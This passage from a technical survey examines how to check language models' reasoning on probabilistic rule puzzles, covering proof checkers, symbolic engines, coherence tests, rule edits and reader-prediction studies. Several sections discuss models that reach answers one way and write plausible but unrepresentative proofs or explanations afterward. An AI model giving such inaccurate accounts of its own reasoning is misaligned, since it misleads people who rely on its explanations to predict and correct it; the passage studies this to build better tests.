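These checkers were designed to test whether a conclusion follows, not how probable it is. Cao and colleagues' system comes closest to checking a probability calculation, because its formal steps can be executable code, which can multiply 0.90 by 0.80.

A PRoSFI-style list for the puzzle in which Dave is both big and sad would need two more columns, one for the probability of each rule and one for the calculation.

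| Step | Uses | Rule and probability | Calculation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dave is big (stated, 1) | Big → green, "usually", 0.90 | 1 × 0.90 | Dave is green: 0.90 |
| 2 | Step 1 | Green → round, "normally", 0.80 | 0.90 × 0.80 | Round through greenness: 0.72 |
| 3 | Dave is sad (stated, 1) | Sad → round, "seldom", 0.15 | 1 × 0.15 | Round through sadness: 0.15 |
| 4 | Steps 2 and 3 | No other path leads to round, and these two share no uncertain step | 1 − 0.28 × 0.85 | Dave is round: 0.762 |

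A checker can test the first three steps one by one. It looks up each stated fact and each adverb in the text, confirms that any earlier step has passed, and repeats the multiplication. Because every chain has to start from a stated fact with probability 1, a model can't pass by halving all its probabilities, as it can under the PCT penalty.

Unlike the other steps, step 4 depends on what the text leaves out. In a proof from hard rules, a valid step remains valid whatever else the text contains. If all green people are round and Dave is green, then Dave is round, and adding more rules can't change that. With probabilistic rules, a model that stopped after step 2 and answered 0.72 would have cited real rules and multiplied correctly, but it would still be wrong because it ignored the rule about sadness. The checker therefore needs the whole text, not only the premises that the step cites.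 It also has to check whether two paths depend on the same uncertain fact.

Claiming a lower bound instead of an exact probability avoids part of this problem. The statement "Dave is round with probability at least 0.72" follows from steps 1 and 2 alone. If none of the other rules in the text uses negation, the statement stays true however many there are, because in ProbLog such rules can raise a probability but not lower it. Multiplying the probabilities of two premises also still gives a valid lower bound when the premises have a common source. In the earlier puzzle where Dave is cold and quiet only if he is green, the product was 0.25 and the correct answer was 0.50, so "at least 0.25" is true but not very informative.

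Combining paths, however, can give too high a probability. Suppose that Dave is green with probability 0.50, that green people are always cold and always quiet, and that cold people and quiet people are always round. Each path gives a probability of 0.50 that Dave is round, and the formula for independent paths gives 0.75. The correct answer is still 0.50, because Dave is round only if he is green. A checker that can't determine whether two paths are independent should accept only the larger of their probabilities as a lower bound.

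A simpler option for RuleTaker-pro is to compute the correct probability of every intermediate fact with ProbLog and have the checker compare each number in the list with ProbLog's. This would catch every wrong number, including those caused by a missing path or a common source. It needs a formal version of each text, which the dataset has but most other texts don't. The hard-rule systems also depend on formal versions of their texts. ProverQA provides a formula for every premise, so a prover could solve its puzzles without a language model. The purpose of training on these puzzles is to teach a model to write the same kind of steps for texts that have no formulas.

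### A valid proof may not be the reason for the answer

A checker compares the steps with the premises. It doesn't examine how the model reached its answer, so a model could arrive at "false" in some other way and then write a valid proof of that answer.

Something like this seems to have happened often in the answer-only model that Chen and colleagues trained. On the hard puzzles, 22% of its responses were sound, but 91% of its answers were right. Each puzzle had two possible answers, so if the model had guessed whenever its reasoning was unsound, it would have been right about 22% + 78% × 0.5 = 61% of the time. Something other than the written argument must have led it to many of its correct answers, unless most of the flaws were minor slips in otherwise useful arguments. Eight of the ten responses checked by hand contained an invalid deduction, which suggests that the flaws weren't all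 minor.

PRoSFI then raised soundness by 54 points and accuracy by less than two. The model may now reach its answers by working through valid steps, or it may reach them much as before and have learned to write better proofs for them. Its five-point gain in accuracy on the harder puzzles fits the first explanation better but doesn't rule out the second. PROOF-R1 leaves the same question open. Its program traces the steps that "support" an answer by following the premises the model listed, and a model can list premises that played no part in its decision.

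Another reason for caution is that the structured list in PRoSFI comes after the free reasoning, so the model may already have its answer before it writes the first step that the prover checks.

To test whether a model's written steps affect its answer, a researcher can change one and let the model continue. Suppose a model has written "Dave is green: 0.90" and the researcher changes this to 0.15. If the model then writes 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, the rest of its text depends on that step. If it still ends with 0.72, the answer probably came from somewhere else, though the model may also have corrected the error. Changing a written step is similar to injecting a belief into a network's activations, but much easier, because the researcher knows exactly where the step is. In Cao and colleagues' system, a researcher could change the result that the program returns and check whether the model's next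 step uses it.

For hard rules, a valid proof from true premises is enough to show that an answer is right, even if the model wrote the proof after reaching the answer. Faithfulness, meaning that the proof reflects how the model got the answer, matters when a reader wants to predict what the model will do on another text, especially one where no checker is running. If the model gets its answers by counting rules, it will fail when the number of rules changes, and a reader couldn't tell this from its proofs, even if they were all valid.

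### What FaithRL means by "faithful"

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "faithful" for a different property. It trains models to answer questions from a set of documents, where an answer requires several pieces of evidence and the dataset records which ones. A step is faithful if it uses only the required evidence, and a verifier checks this for each step. When a response scores above average, training makes only its faithful steps more likely. When a response scores below average, training makes only its unfaithful steps less likely.

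During this training, the share of faithful steps written by Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. Two methods that reward only the outcome brought no meaningful improvement. Averaged over three sets of questions, FaithRL gave correct responses 82.4% of the time, about the same as ordinary answer-only training (82.8%), and halved the share of wrong answers from 14.4% to 7.3%. (The remaining responses declined to answer a question that had an answer.)

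That result is useful, but it isn't about faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, which concerns the process that produced the answer. The two meanings can conflict. Suppose a model guesses its answer about whether Dave is round from the mix of adverbs in the text, then writes out the two correct rules. Its steps would count as faithful under FaithRL's definition because they use exactly the required evidence, but they misrepresent how the model got its answer. If the model instead wrote "texts with this many adverbs like 'usually' tend to have high answers", it would accurately describe a bad method, and FaithRL would train it to stop writing such descriptions.

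Gui and colleagues also assume that a model using only the required evidence won't give a wrong answer. They tested their assumptions on their training data and report that the assumptions held more than 80% of the time. In the other cases, a model could cite the right documents and still combine them incorrectly, which is the kind of error a prover is meant to catch.

### Handing the calculation to an engine

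A more radical solution is to take the calculation away from the language model. Logic-LM and LINC, two systems from 2023, have a model translate a text into logical formulas and then use a solver for the deduction. QUITE uses ProbLog to do the same for uncertain premises. After their work on PCT, Nafar and colleagues also used a probabilistic logic program in this way.

In such a system, the final number is ProbLog's result, and a reader can see every rule ProbLog used to compute it.

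The language model still writes the program, and the program doesn't show how the model produced it. If the model translates "usually" as 0.85, ProbLog correctly computes 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. If the model leaves out the rule about sad people, ProbLog returns 0.72 instead of 0.762. If the model reverses the second rule, so that round people are normally green, ProbLog can derive roundness only through sadness and returns 0.15.

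In the VeriLogic experiments, Lean accepted only 58.0% of the model's first attempts to translate a puzzle into Lean. After the model revised its work using Lean's error messages, Lean accepted 99.6%. Over the same rounds of revision, the share of puzzles with an accepted proof rose from 42.3% to 76.4%.

However, Lean can accept a wrong translation, so 99.6% is not the share of translations that are correct. Lean rejects a translation that uses an undeclared name or combines things of the wrong type. It can't check the translation against the meaning of the English sentence, so it would accept a reversed rule. Probabilities can also be wrong without causing an error. One of the training programs about watchmakers and pickleball players, written by a language model, ran without errors but gave an ordinary result a probability of 0.

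A reader can find such errors by comparing the program with the text, rule by rule. For Dave's puzzle, that means checking three rules and two facts, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. For a long document, she would also have to look for rules that the model left out, which takes about as much work as translating the document herself.

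## Testing explanations by questions, rule edits and human readers

Users of a language model usually can't examine its activations, and a PCT model produces no written steps or program for them to read. They can still test it by asking related questions, changing a rule in the text and asking again, or checking whether a reader can predict its answers.

### Asking about a statement and its opposite

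The laws of probability link the answers to related questions. A model that gives 0.90 to "Dave is green" has to give 0.10 to "Dave is not green", and anyone can check this without knowing whether either number is right.

Breaking the laws of probability can cost money. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 to "the claim is supported" and 0.60 to "the claim is not supported", and its owner is willing to buy bets at those prices, each paying 1 if it wins. Someone can sell the owner both bets for 1.30. Exactly one will win, so the owner loses 0.30 either way.

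Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran checks of this kind on Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. They compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, and read Qwen's probabilities in two ways. The *first-token* readout uses the probabilities Qwen assigns to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply. For the *stated* readout, they asked Qwen to write a probability for each answer.

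Li and colleagues used 160 items from two public datasets. In 100 of them, the model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it judges whether passages from medical research support "yes", "no" or neither as the answer to a question. Every item has three possible labels, and Li and colleagues stated in the questions that exactly one applies. For each label X, they asked whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. They also asked once per item which label applies, for a total of ten questions per item.

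The table shows the average size of the violations.

| What must hold | Jev | Qwen, first token |
|---|---|---|
| "X" and "not X" add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| "X" and "one of the other two" add up to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| The three single labels add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "One of the other two" equals the sum of those two | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "Not X" equals "one of the other two" | 0.060 | 0.106 |
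| The yes-or-no answer for X equals its multiple-choice probability | 0.091 | 0.131 |

The first row, the study's main result, covers 480 question pairs. Its 95% confidence intervals are 0.055 to 0.072 for Jev and 0.270 to 0.316 for Qwen. When Qwen stated its probabilities, its violation was 0.122. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the first-token readout amounted to answering "no" to both a statement and its negation.

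Jev gives slightly different numbers when asked the same question again, and this noise alone would produce some violations. Li and colleagues asked every question twice and estimated that a perfectly coherent model with the same noise would have a mean violation of 0.013. Jev's mean violation is about five times as large, so Jev is not fully coherent, though it is more coherent than Qwen.

They also tested two other explanations for the gap between the models, and the gap remained in both tests. The first was confidence. A model that answers near 0 or 1 has little room to violate the first identity, so confidence alone can make it look coherent. On the 253 pairs where both models gave similar probabilities to "X", the violations were 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. The second was that double negatives such as "not contradiction" might have confused Qwen. Without those labels, Qwen's violation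 rose to 0.385, while Jev's was 0.057.

The study used only one wording for each kind of question. "Not X" and "one of the other two" mean the same thing here, yet Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its main violation. Some of what the study measured may therefore be sensitivity to wording rather than a failure of logic.

Filbry and colleagues found that models become much more coherent when they can see their earlier answers. This didn't happen with Jev. When Li and colleagues sent all ten questions in one request, its mean violation was still 0.064.

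### The readout changes the verdict

Qwen's probabilities for "X" and "not X" should add up to 1. On average, they added up to 0.74 with the first-token readout and 1.05 with stated probabilities, so a researcher who used only one method would conclude that Qwen rejects too much or accepts too much, depending on the method.

Even the ranking of the models depends on the measure. Jev's mean violation was about half that of Qwen's stated probabilities, but 19.0% of Jev's pairs had totals more than 0.1 away from 1, compared with 11.9% of Qwen's. Qwen's violations were rare but large because 70% of the probabilities it stated were 0.95 or 0.05. Two such answers add up to exactly 1 if Qwen accepts one statement and rejects the other, but to 1.90 if it accepts both.

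Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect with questions that need two facts. For example, a model can be asked where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born, or be given the first fact and asked where Tolkien was born. It should be at least as confident about the second question. Matta and colleagues measured a Qwen model's confidence by asking each question 16 times and counting how often it gave the same answer. The model was less confident about the easier question in 31% of cases. Measures based on the model's own judgement of its answer gave confidence scores that were almost all near certainty, and the easier question then scored lower in as few as 4.9% of cases. A model that is always certain passes such tests easily because it is equally confident about both questions.

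Some of the 31% may be noise. If a model's true rate of giving its main answer is 80% on both questions, chance alone will make its count over 16 tries lower for the easier question in about 40% of cases. Li and colleagues estimated the noise for Jev, but Matta and colleagues give no such estimate for the easier-question test. They argue that their violations are real because one kind grew when they took more samples, but that kind involved reworded prompts, not easier questions.

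The RoBERTa models trained with PCT have a single output, which is trained to be a probability, so researchers don't have to choose between ways of reading an answer from them. Calanzone and colleagues did have to choose, and their model's score on reversed rules depended heavily on the words it had to answer with.

### Calibrated on average, incoherent on single items

Calibration is a property of averages, so errors on individual items can cancel out. Suppose a model judges 400 people, 200 of whom are green.

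| People | Answer to "is green" | Answer to "is not green" | Sum | Actually green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 70 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 50 |

The model gives "is green" a probability of 0.60 for the 200 people in the first two rows, and 120 of them (60%) are green. Its other answers are equally well calibrated. A calibration test on either question would therefore not detect that, for half the people, the model's two answers add up to 1.20 or 0.80.

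A coherence check can sometimes reveal a calibration error even when the correct answers are unknown. In Li and colleagues' data, exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so the probabilities a model gives when judging each label separately should average one third. Jev's averaged 0.38. Testing its multiple-choice answers would not have revealed this error, because the probabilities in those answers always add up to 1.

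Calibration and coherence can improve together or separately. Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with a version trained further on human feedback. The second version was somewhat better calibrated, but its violations of the product rule for two-step questions were 15% larger. When they asked a smaller Llama model to think step by step, its calibration error fell by 22% and its violations by 41%. They describe calibration as "orthogonal" to coherence, but the result for the smaller model doesn't fit that description well.

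A model can also be calibrated and coherent without using any information about the item. Li and colleagues point out that assigning probability 1/3 to every single label and 2/3 to every complement satisfies all their identities. These answers are also calibrated, because a single-label statement is true one time in three.

Passing either test also doesn't show how a model got its numbers. A programmer could make any model satisfy the first identity by asking it only for the probability that "Dave is green" and subtracting that from one to get the probability that "Dave is not green". Jev's design isn't public, so Li and colleagues don't attribute its coherence to any mechanism.

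### Writing the checks as formulas

Li and colleagues worked out their identities by hand for one kind of question. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general system, ModelLog, in which a researcher writes each check as a logical formula. For example, "exactly one of these two completions is acceptable" tests negation, and "if the first is acceptable, so is the second" tests an implication. A program then adds the probabilities of the truth assignments that satisfy the formula, as the semantic loss does.

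Some formulas are easy to satisfy by chance, so ModelLog also computes the total for a model that gives every statement 0.5. The score compares the two:

score = (model's total − chance total) / (1 − chance total)

Three of the four truth assignments satisfy "A implies B", so its chance total is 0.75. The earlier model that gave A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.3 had a total of 0.37, so it scores (0.37 − 0.75) / 0.25 = −1.52, far worse than chance.

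Richardson and colleagues tested 12 models that had learned only to predict text, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. On negation, every model beat chance in less than a quarter of the examples. On implications such as "if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal", the smallest Gemma 3 model beat chance in 80% of examples and the largest in 45%. The larger model tended to give "dog" a higher probability than "mammal". Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse, because "dog" may simply be the more natural next word. They adjust the probabilities for the number of plausible words, but natural completions are hard to separate from true ones.

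ModelLog suits facts that are either true or false, but its scores would mislead on Dave's puzzle. A perfect model gives "Dave is green" a probability of 0.90 and "Dave is not green" a probability of 0.10. ModelLog treats the two answers as independent, so it calculates the probability that exactly one is true as 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The perfect model therefore scores only (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64. Checking the equations directly, as Li and colleagues do, is better for uncertain rules.

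### Changing a rule and asking again

Coherence checks change the question but not the text, while a *rule edit* changes a rule in the text and keeps the question the same. A researcher then checks whether the answer changes by the right amount. In the short version of Dave's puzzle, Dave is big, big people are usually green, and green people are normally round. Adding a rule that doesn't affect him, such as "cold people are often quiet", should leave the answer unchanged.

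| Edit | Dave is green | Dave is round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Change "normally" to "seldom" in the second rule | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Swap "usually" and "normally" | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Reverse the second rule, so that round people are normally green | 0.90 | 0 |
| Change "often" to "never" in the rule about cold people | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Each edit exposes a different fault. A model that has memorised its answer will still give 0.72 after the first edit. A model that multiplies the probabilities for the right adverbs but ignores a rule's direction will fail when the second rule is reversed. A model that relies on the mix of adverbs in the text may change its answer when only the rule about cold people changes. The swap is useful because the correct final answer stays the same while the intermediate one falls.

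A computer can make many such edits to RuleTaker-pro texts, since ProbLog gives the correct answer to each edited one. Nafar and colleagues ran a cruder version of this test, without any rules.

Researchers have applied this idea to hard rules for some years. *RobustLR* (2022) describes two kinds of test, small edits that usually change the correct answer and logically equivalent rewordings that leave it unchanged. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) automates the editing. A program changes one operator in a logical version of each problem, for instance "or" to "and", or "to the right of" to "to the left of". A solver finds the new correct answer, and a language model rewrites the sentence to match the edit. The researchers tested seven models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, asking each for a chain of thought.

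The next table shows results on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people. The first two columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy after one edit. The last column shows how often the model gave the old answer when the edit had made that answer wrong.

| Model | Edit keeps the answer | Edit changes the answer | Old answer given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | 27.5 |
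| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | 15.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | 23.2 |

Three of these models did much worse when the edit changed the correct answer. Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that models may rely on patterns from the original problems, which are public. The last column is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because FOLIO problems have three possible answers, so a model that guesses wrong on an edited problem will give the old answer about half the time. Thatikonda and colleagues attribute Qwen's drop to difficulty with the reasoning instead, since Qwen seldom gave the old answer.

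A model's accuracy can also stay stable while many of its individual answers change. When Thatikonda and colleagues edited FOLIO problems without changing the correct answers, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy stayed between 81% and 82%. But its answers to 16% of the edited problems had switched between right and wrong after one edit, and to 27% after two. Some of these switches may be ordinary variation between runs, so a test of this kind should also repeat the unedited problems.

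These edits have right and wrong answers but no probabilities. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports a test closer to Dave's puzzle. Models state a probability before and after reading a sentence that should strengthen or weaken a claim. On average, the probabilities moved the right way, ending 35 to 57 points higher after a strengthening sentence than after a weakening one. But between 7% and 29% of the sentences, depending on the model, didn't change the stated probability, possibly because the models favoured round numbers. The dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so it can't be used to judge whether a move was too large or too small.

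In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), irrelevant additions moved the estimated probabilities by 0.047 in one comparison and 0.072 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contradictory evidence moved them by 0.174 and 0.258, nearly always in the right direction. The order of the evidence also affected the estimates, although it shouldn't have.

None of these tests changes a rule's stated probability and checks how much the model's answer changes. Dave's puzzle makes that possible because the correct answer falls by a known amount, from 0.72 to 0.135. A fine-tuned RoBERTa is also easier to test than a chatbot because it gives the same number each time it reads the same text, whereas some models in *Hearsay or Fact?* gave answers 8 to 10 points apart when asked the same thing twice.

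### Whether readers can use an explanation

An explanation should help a reader do something with the model, such as predict its answer to a changed question, find an error or understand how several probabilities combine.

Researchers have paid most attention to prediction, which they call *counterfactual simulatability*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test. A predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed question. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the model's explanation. Any improvement is due to the explanation. The first guess is needed for comparison because a predictor may guess well without the explanation. For example, a reader who knows the adverbs' values can work out 0.135 for the edited puzzle.

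The predictor has to guess the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the predictor's instructions include a warning that assuming the model is right will not work. Suppose a model has memorised 0.72 and explains it as "0.90 × 0.80". A reader who trusts that explanation will predict 0.135 for the edited text, but the model will answer 0.72 again. The unfaithful explanation makes the reader's prediction worse, which is how the test can expose it.

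Language models often stand in for human readers in these studies. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted how two Qwen models would behave on changed prompts. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations didn't help the predictors. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones. The study also cites earlier work in which explanations of classification decisions about tabular data did help. RuleTaker-pro is more like that data than like open-ended prompts, so its explanations might be easier to use.

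Results with language models as predictors may not carry over to people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore uses both human users and language models, who make predictions before and after seeing the explanation. It treats prediction success as a measure of how useful an explanation is. None of these prediction studies involved a model trained on probabilistic rules, so they don't show whether PCT helps a reader.

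A study of PCT could show readers a text and the model's answer to "Dave is round", and also show half of them its answer to "Dave is green". All the readers would then predict the model's answers to edited versions of the text. They would need to know the value assigned to each adverb and how ProbLog treats a rule like the one about sad people, or the study would measure how well they guess these conventions.

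Finding errors needs a separate test, and PCT might make them harder to find because training for consistency can remove the contradictions that reveal them. In Nafar and colleagues' rabbit example, the answers of the model without PCT clearly break the rule that links them, so a reader who compares them can see that something is wrong. In their "problem" case with PCT, the final answer is just as wrong, but the two answers fit the rule, so comparing them no longer reveals the mistake. A study could measure this by asking readers to mark the first wrong answer in a chain, for models trained with and without the penalty.

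### Four imagined models

The tests catch different failures, as shown by four imagined models that read the short version of Dave's puzzle. The first answers correctly. The second has memorised the right answers to this text and gives them even when the rules change. The third halves every correct answer, and the fourth always answers 0. A model passes a test if its result is within 0.10 of the target.

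| Test and target | Correct | Memorised | Halved | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: "Dave is round" is 0.72 | 0.72, pass | 0.72, pass | 0.36, fail | 0, fail |
| Constraint satisfaction: both rules' violations are 0 | 0, pass | 0, pass | 0, pass | 0, pass |
| Known fact: "Dave is big" is 1 | 1, pass | 1, pass | 0.50, fail | 0, fail |
| Coherence: "green" and "not green" add up to 1 | 1, pass | 1, pass | 0.50, fail | 0, fail |
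| Relevant edit ("normally" to "seldom"): "round" falls by 0.585 | 0.585, pass | 0, fail | 0.29, fail | 0, fail |
| Irrelevant edit: "round" does not change | 0, pass | 0, pass | 0, pass | 0, pass |

Constraint satisfaction detects answers that don't fit the rules, such as 0.90 for green together with 0.30 for round. It doesn't detect the halved and all-zero models, because their wrong answers are consistent with one another. It also doesn't detect the memorised model on the original text, but it would on the edited text, where the answer of 0.72 is far from 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135.

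The known-fact test easily catches the halved and all-zero models because the text states the right answer, but a model that copies stated facts correctly and then combines them badly would pass. The coherence check catches the same two models and doesn't need the correct answers, but a model could pass it with any two answers that add up to 1, such as 0.45 for green and 0.55 for not green.

The accuracy test detects two of the three faulty models but not the memorised one. The relevant rule edit detects all three because it is scored on the size of the change in the answer. If only the new answer were scored, the halved model would pass, since its answer of 0.0675 is within 0.10 of the correct 0.135. At the looser tolerance of 0.25, the all-zero model would pass too.

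All four models pass the irrelevant-edit test, though a model that ignores the text can pass it too. The test is meant to catch models that respond to the wrong parts of the text, such as the mix of adverbs.

Even the correct model might compute its answers for green and round separately, and only tests on its activations could show whether it did.
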